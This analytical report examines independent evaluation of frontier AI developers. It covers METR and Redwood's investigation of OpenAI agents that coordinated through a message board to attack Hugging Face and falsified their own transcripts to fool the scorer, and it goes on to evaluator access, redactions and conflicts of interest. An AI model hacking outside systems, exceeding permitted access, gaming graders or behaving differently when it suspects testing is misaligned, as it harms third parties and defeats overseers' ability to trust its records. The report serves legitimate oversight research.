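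The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take too long. The next draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and on 12 August OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. The prospect of publishing that caveat may have helped change OpenAI's mind, though OpenAI had also had more time to collect the data.

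For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models that mentioned the message board. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. They concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because its Wilson interval starts at about 95%. The search could also miss agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, although the 285 earlier transcripts, which OpenAI had selected differently, should include some of those.

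With the fuller data, the investigators also discovered that the agents had falsified some of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that were not what they appeared to be. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to fool people.

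An earlier scan for deception had not detected the tampering. The investigators found the first examples while following up on that scan, then wrote another scan specifically for tampering. It found the 96 cases but missed several others, including one involving the agent that had started the board. The investigators wrote that they could not rule out more extensive falsification or clearer attempts to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

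### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the investigators covered in practice. They could not study the agents' use of such boards in training from May onwards, or the events of 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

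The agreed questions also left out a lot. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* lists among the omissions the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The questions also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had suggested all three in July in a general proposal for such reviews.

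About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of HPIM, a model the investigators could not run. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was probably the investigation's most serious scientific limitation. Replays had led Anthropic to change its explanation of the PyPI attack, but with HPIM the investigators had to rely on what the agents had written at the time. They could not, for example, restart the agents with a note saying that the scorer checked only the flag and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

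The AI analysts also caused problems. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

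GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. These weaknesses affect judgements about whether an agent meant to deceive somebody more than they affect counts of messages on the board. The counts depend mostly on simple text searches, while the judgements depend on an analyst that may have been too sympathetic.

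The investigators also had incomplete records, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why OpenAI did not preserve the rest. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gap partly to resets of the agents' machines, which erased recent activity, and to transcripts that ended early. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but they could not explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July.

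### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. At 37 pages, it was shorter than the investigators' 91-page report, Fortune noted, but it covered much of what the investigators could not. It drew on their work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI admitted missing several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through the shared software service, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Two of these three warnings fell within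 the period METR and Redwood could examine, but OpenAI's handling of them was out of scope.

OpenAI also offered an explanation based on HPIM's training, which had taught the model to persist and to work with other agents. In old training records, OpenAI found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for exploiting its environment, and that both behaviors had become more common as training went on. This explanation may be the most useful part of either report for preventing another attack, but no outsider has checked it. Nor has any outsider checked OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

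OpenAI's figures strengthen the investigators' account of the role of impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossibility may not fully explain this, since agents also joined the board more often when they had more room to reason, and an agent that can't finish its task tends to keep going for longer.

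The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", whereas the investigators thought that most already had a way to get the flag and wanted to learn about the scorer. Many agents showed both interests, so the accounts are closer than they sound, but OpenAI's version makes the attack look more like ordinary exam cheating.

OpenAI and the investigators also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none of them "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, which they took to be the real record. Both statements could be correct if OpenAI's graders and monitors read some other log, but neither report mentions one. If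 they read the same transcripts, OpenAI was wrong about a safeguard it plans to rely on more heavily. An investigation with a wider scope could have settled this by comparing the transcripts with the logs that the graders and monitors read.

The reports agree on some findings, such as that agents seldom tried to deceive humans. This agreement only modestly confirms those findings, because OpenAI chose or collected all the data the investigators used, and its staff told the investigators what OpenAI had found so far.

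### Was it a real investigation?

*The New York Times* covered the terms of the investigation in "After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash". In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute under the same title, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify the limits on the investigation. Khlaaf argues that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

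Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, made a similar comparison, arguing that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer had limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune agreed and called for a regulator with the power to make AI companies cooperate.

The comparison is strongest on OpenAI's own conduct. An air-crash investigator would ask why staff let the tests continue after the June alert, and METR and Redwood could not. The comparison is less fair to their work on the agents' behaviour. Their main findings there rest on a nearly complete set of transcripts, and OpenAI eventually supplied far more data than it did at first.

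Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the small team behind *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, its narrow questions and its use of GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which the model had taken part. One argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators next time. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data, and that the result was much better than having only the company's account.

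OpenAI had considerable influence over the text. It could remove any non-public information, and its comments led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. But the investigators published findings that are in tension with OpenAI's own account, including the falsified records, and stated that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the findings, though it doesn't show how the report would have read if the investigators had no obligations to OpenAI.

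Wijk and colleagues defended the exercise as "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". They thought it very valuable to involve outsiders early, while the developer was still working out what had happened. They also praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and gathering data during a busy time. OpenAI was letting investigators in voluntarily in July 2026, so one who waited for the power to demand everything might have got no access.

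They acknowledged in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims but did not say which passages would otherwise have been different, so readers can't correct for this influence.

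## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

The Hugging Face investigators could study what OpenAI's agents had done, but they could not run the main model to see whether it would do the same in other circumstances. Outsiders who test a model before its release can usually run it, but they know much less about how the developer trained it or how staff use it.

### What each level of access makes possible

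Black-box access, the most basic arrangement, lets an evaluator send prompts to a finished model and read its answers. This is often enough to measure hacking ability, because an exploit either works or doesn't. It is less useful for predicting how a model will behave outside a test, because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

An evaluator who can also read the raw chain of thought can see when a model writes that it is probably in a test. Permission to edit the chain of thought is even more useful. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing o3's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only query o3 might therefore have underestimated its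 covert behaviour by nearly half.

Models can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in Mythos Preview's activations 6.5% of the time, but the model wrote that it suspected a test only 0.8% of the time. Developers can suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research argues that developers who use such a tool in their own safety tests should give outside evaluators an equivalent. It also wants evaluators to be able to retrain models and to test versions with weaker safety training, because safety training may hide a bad tendency without removing it.

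Checkpoints are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. With checkpoints and training records, an evaluator can find out when a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it. OpenAI says it sometimes rewarded cheating when training the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider would need this kind of access to check that claim.

Internal documents let an evaluator compare a company's claims with the evidence behind them. For its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR received non-public material as well as the risk report. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was minor, but the survey had few respondents, and someone reading only the summary would probably not have noticed it.

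Evaluators who work inside a company can also learn things they didn't know to ask about. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop in training, track decisions about those models and talk directly to employees. These evaluators can judge whether a company follows its own safety rules, which testing a model would not reveal.

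### Could tests of finished models have caught the 2026 incidents?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also repeats older objections that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company before the model is released, and that testing the model doesn't test the company's monitoring and procedures.

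This argument is convincing for the Hugging Face attack. Most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so outside evaluators would have had no final version to test. METR tested the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release in June. But agents had been using message boards in training since May, and an evaluator with access to the training transcripts could have noticed it weeks before the attack.

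The argument is weaker for the break-ins from Irregular's environment. Anthropic later used a simulated hacking task to reproduce similar behaviour in finished models. An outsider with ordinary model access could have built the same kind of test, though none is known to have done so before the incidents.

An evaluator in Anthropic's offices might not have noticed the open connection either, because it was in Irregular's network. The evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts, but somebody would still have had to search them.

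### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

Evaluators who see a company's secrets usually must accept limits on what they publish. Some of METR's early agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the developer for approval. After METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. They covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

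The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not veto it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice only. They could, however, redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

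Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR wrote its private reports before asking for that approval. A company could therefore have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part.

Letting companies withdraw without public disclosure may have helped persuade four competitors to join an exercise with no established template. But if companies with bad results are the most likely to withdraw, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could avoid this in a future exercise by naming the participants at the start, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

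On 20 October, METR published its review of Anthropic's case on misalignment. Anthropic apparently had a veto over the review but did not use it or remove anything. Readers still could not check all of METR's reasoning, because its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on examples missing from the public risk report. A review without redactions may still depend on evidence that readers can't see, because an evaluator can avoid redactions by describing secret evidence only in general terms.

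The redactions were much heavier in METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed-up. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR could be open about this because its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, allows it to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. That is better than the rule in the Frontier Risk Report, under which readers learned of a redaction only if METR considered it important enough.

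A company can influence a review through redactions, and also by changing the report under review. In May, METR dealt with such changes by publishing two versions of its review, which readers can compare. One covered Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make.

### The pledges of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

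Amodei compared the idea to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, since a bank can't make its supervisors leave. But an evaluator that can't give orders can still inform the public, as long as the company can't stop it from publishing.

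Both companies also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. On 15 October, it reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

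Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team of six has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to the article, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

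Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can describe the redactions and say publicly whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms give Anthropic much less control than it had over METR's November study. METR began that study in August, before the September pledge, presumably under an older agreement. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. If the new categories include such information, the October terms may make little difference to studies of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

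OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before findings are published. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the systems meant to keep them aligned and under control. It will look at whether training encouraged this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

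METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards) to date. METR will have access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work will last six weeks from early December, and a more complete assessment should follow in early 2027. Transluce can request more access as the work proceeds, and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

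Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside check than the other three projects.

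The table compares the main engagements whose publication terms are known.

| Engagement | Scope | What the company can block or remove | What the evaluator can disclose about this | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report, May | Set by METR | Its own non-public information; it could also leave silently | Redactions METR judged highly relevant | Some supporting details |
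| METR, misalignment review, October | One section of Anthropic's risk report | Apparently the whole review | Not stated | Apparently nothing |
| METR, research speed-up study, November | AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | Most of the most informative evidence |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Information in narrow categories set in advance | What kind of redactions Anthropic made and whether they were justified | Too early to tell |
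| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November | Four claims about subversion | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions | Too early to tell |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December | OpenAI's alignment tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Too early to tell |

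### Do OpenAI's terms fall short of its pledge?

Several AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme is much more limited than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

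Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who wants to raise a concern without management knowing.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

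That may be true, but the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a developer can offer considerably more. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the White House accord, but points out that OpenAI announced the programme without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

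How much the gaps in access matter depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out. METR can probably learn more about a training run from transcripts and checkpoints than from Slack, but Slack and informal conversations would be more useful for studying how staff respond to warnings.

In June, on-call staff advised that a suspicious run could continue. An evaluator who could read staff messages, or whom a worried engineer could approach directly, might have been able to question that advice. But six people can't follow every conversation in a large company, so they could still have missed it.

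The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models could also hide an important finding. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar model dangerous, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete findings. It could not publish the result, even though people outside OpenAI might be at risk.

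Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

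This rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours and mistakes. But it would also cover honest opinions, which are often impossible to verify. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed Anthropic's agreement to publish one researcher's opinion about hiring's role in the company's speed-up.

### What secrecy costs the reader

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. A developer that saw an evaluator's private test questions could train a model to answer them.

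Some of this secrecy does readers little harm. Nobody needs customer data to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a short delay before an evaluator publishes a flaw in a monitor gives the developer time to fix it. But the delay needs a fixed end date, or a developer could keep an embarrassing finding private for as long as it claimed to be working on a fix.

Apollo Research argues for outside reviews of training, saying that a third party can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This works well when the question is narrow and the evidence is clear. For example, if Apollo searched a set of training records and reported that none rewarded a model for disabling its monitors, a reader who trusted Apollo's competence and honesty would not need to see the records.

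Trusting METR to report the redacted evidence honestly is not enough for its November study. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it, so another competent researcher might have interpreted it differently. Readers can still examine the public benchmark data, but METR's estimates from those data varied widely with its assumptions.

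Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. If AI is speeding up research faster than companies can make AI safe, publishing details that help competitors speed up their own research would add to the danger. But the same details are commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which concern lay behind a particular redaction. METR can partly judge this because it has seen the missing material. Its new right to say whether a redaction is justified could be very useful, if it is willing to criticise Anthropic.

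Developers also have some choice about what to keep secret. In November, OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent sign". The data gives outsiders another way to study OpenAI's pace of progress without relying on an evaluator's account.

When the evidence has to stay private, Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator, who would make an estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates were close, readers would have more reason to trust them. If one evaluator concluded that progress had doubled and the other that it had barely changed, readers would learn how much the answer depended on who interpreted the evidence.

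## How independent are evaluators of the companies they test?

A second estimate would add little if both evaluators had the same reasons to please Anthropic. An outsider can easily check some of those reasons by asking who pays an evaluator, who chooses it and can drop it, whether its staff own shares in the developer or hope to work there, and what else it sells to the developer.

In their published statements, developers and evaluators largely agree on what independence should require. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from twelve research organisations, adds that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend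 on the findings.

### Who pays

The developers are ordinary commercial customers of Irregular. Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the $80 million investment Irregular announced in 2025, and Sequoia also owns part of OpenAI. That stake is unlikely to make an Irregular engineer change a score. Irregular probably faces more pressure from having so few possible customers, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. In August, it waited until its customers had commented publicly before publishing its account of the break-ins, and it left Google's incident for Google to disclose. Such discretion is normal for a security contractor, but it gives the customers some control over what the public learns.

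Apollo Research also charges for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for the market rate and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. Apollo published these rules in November 2025, two months before it announced that it was becoming a for-profit company and would sell monitoring tools. The rules don't stop it from selling those tools to a developer it evaluates. If OpenAI became a large customer, Apollo would no longer meet the Forum's condition on other business.

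METR takes no fees from developers. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce can, and according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees gave 6%, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing the alignment tests of OpenAI, whose main competitor is Anthropic.

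METR's rule on donations has an obvious gap because it covers employees but not investors, so METR would refuse a small gift from an Anthropic engineer but could accept a large one from an Anthropic investor. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and he is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in the same round. Either may since have sold his shares or given them away, but the rule would allow gifts from both even if they had not.

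These donors may also push METR in the opposite direction. Many people who fund research on loss of control of AI do so because they fear it, and METR's work looks more valuable when the danger looks greater. This pressure won't necessarily cancel out the pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't depend on the companies it tests for income. But it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and help run public services. In 2025 the government signed agreements about such work with Anthropic and OpenAI, so ministers might not welcome a damning report on either company.

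Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the hardest to reconcile with the Forum's conditions. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. The companies' other business ties may matter more than the fee. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Because Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

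### Who can end the relationship

None of these evaluators can require a developer to give them access. Developers choose which private evaluators can test their models, and British law doesn't oblige developers to give UK AISI a model before release. So even an evaluator with secure funding can lose its access.

METR is unusually frank about its dependence on companies. In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and admit that worries about future investigations affected their drafting. The same pressure presumably applies to METR's other reports, even where it isn't disclosed.

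An unpaid evaluator may also get most of its evidence from the developer. METR assessed the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and on background from its own earlier work (METR, 2026). It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

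### Shares, friends and job offers

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies this test to the whole field and doubts that the field passes. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

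*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports, citing METR's own disclosures, that one member of the METR team that studied Anthropic's research speed-up was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR could still answer "No" to the employment question in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because the question covers only staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

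The same question did not pick up Tom Cunningham's past employment at OpenAI. He left for METR and later worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Job talks between an evaluator and the company being tested seem a more serious problem than past employment there. A former employee may feel loyal, resentful or neither, but someone waiting for an offer could lose it if the assessment goes badly for the company.

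Evaluators also find it hard to avoid hiring people who used to work at the companies they test. Jade Leung, UK AISI's former chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People learn how frontier models work mainly by working on them, so an evaluator that refused to hire former developers would know less about the models it was testing.

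A different kind of conflict arises when a competitor of the tested company invests in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the work. The investment might make Goodfire stricter with OpenAI rather than more lenient. OpenAI might also worry about its secrets reaching Anthropic, although the public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

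### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, days after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR, the blogger SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges first cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

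Gyges writes that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free credits, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. METR can't pay salaries with credits, but without them it would have to do less research or raise much more money.

Evaluators can also receive money indirectly from people with a stake in the companies they test. The charity Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, Gyges writes, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that RAND was always meant to pass the money on to METR, but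 admits having no proof.

The grant should be disclosed whatever RAND intended. METR's funding page doesn't name RAND or Coefficient, although its list of donors ends with "many others". Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some wealthy investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such investors no longer profit personally, but the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises.

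Gyges is also right that METR is much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. METR's site names 25 technical staff, more than Gyges jokingly suggests, but only six of them are working inside Anthropic.

METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical, which counts against Gyges's argument that METR has to stay friendly to keep its access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised Anthropic's case in May, before Gyges's post. Two harsher reviews followed the post, one by Jurkovic and colleagues in October and one in November, in which METR disputed Anthropic's position on its safety threshold.

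Anthropic let METR publish all three, including the October review, which it could have vetoed. It also began giving METR employee-like access in October, five months after the first of the three. These cases are good evidence that METR doesn't only tell Anthropic what it wants to hear.

They are weaker evidence that METR could tell a developer that its model was too dangerous to release or to use internally. METR has not yet publicly reached that conclusion about an Anthropic model. It agreed that the risk was low, or probably low, in the other review it published that spring, in both autumn reviews and in the 2025 review. A developer can tolerate a critic who questions its evidence but accepts its conclusion, and may even look more credible as a result.

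The models METR reviewed may all have been safe enough, as their developers claimed. An honest evaluator and a timid one would both agree with the developer in that case, so METR's agreement doesn't show which kind of evaluator it is. Readers also see only the reviews that METR published.

Gyges goes too far in writing that METR was never meaningfully independent, since the critical reviews were substantive and embarrassed Anthropic. But Gyges's objection to Amodei's banking comparison is still valid.

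Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be a relatively cheap way to settle part of the dispute. The firm could examine friendships, relationships and talks about jobs in confidence, so METR would not have to publish its employees' private lives.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on individual employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

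OpenAI said that three researchers it had parted ways with had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, it added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust".

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired said that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). They also accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

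Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher's job can include working with evaluators while company rules limit what the researcher may share with them. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what they had permission to share, and whether OpenAI usually enforced its rules this strictly.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees, the dismissals may discourage others from sharing information with evaluators. An employee who isn't sure whether a document is too sensitive to share now has a strong reason to withhold it. California's SB 53 helps only a little, because it protects certain reports about catastrophic danger when employees make them to the authorities or to people inside the company, but not when they make them to a private evaluator.

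Clear rules would help both sides. Under OpenAI's November terms for Apollo, Apollo's team can talk freely only to approved OpenAI employees. Those employees at least know that they can speak freely with Apollo, but the terms are less helpful to someone who has noticed a problem and isn't on the approved list.

### What the rules for auditors would change

Financial auditors also examine companies that pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

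The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same clients. It makes a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and it requires the lead audit partner to hand over the audit after five years. US securities rules also bar people on the audit, and their spouses or live-in partners, from owning shares in the client. The accounting profession's own rules require an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to report it and leave the audit.

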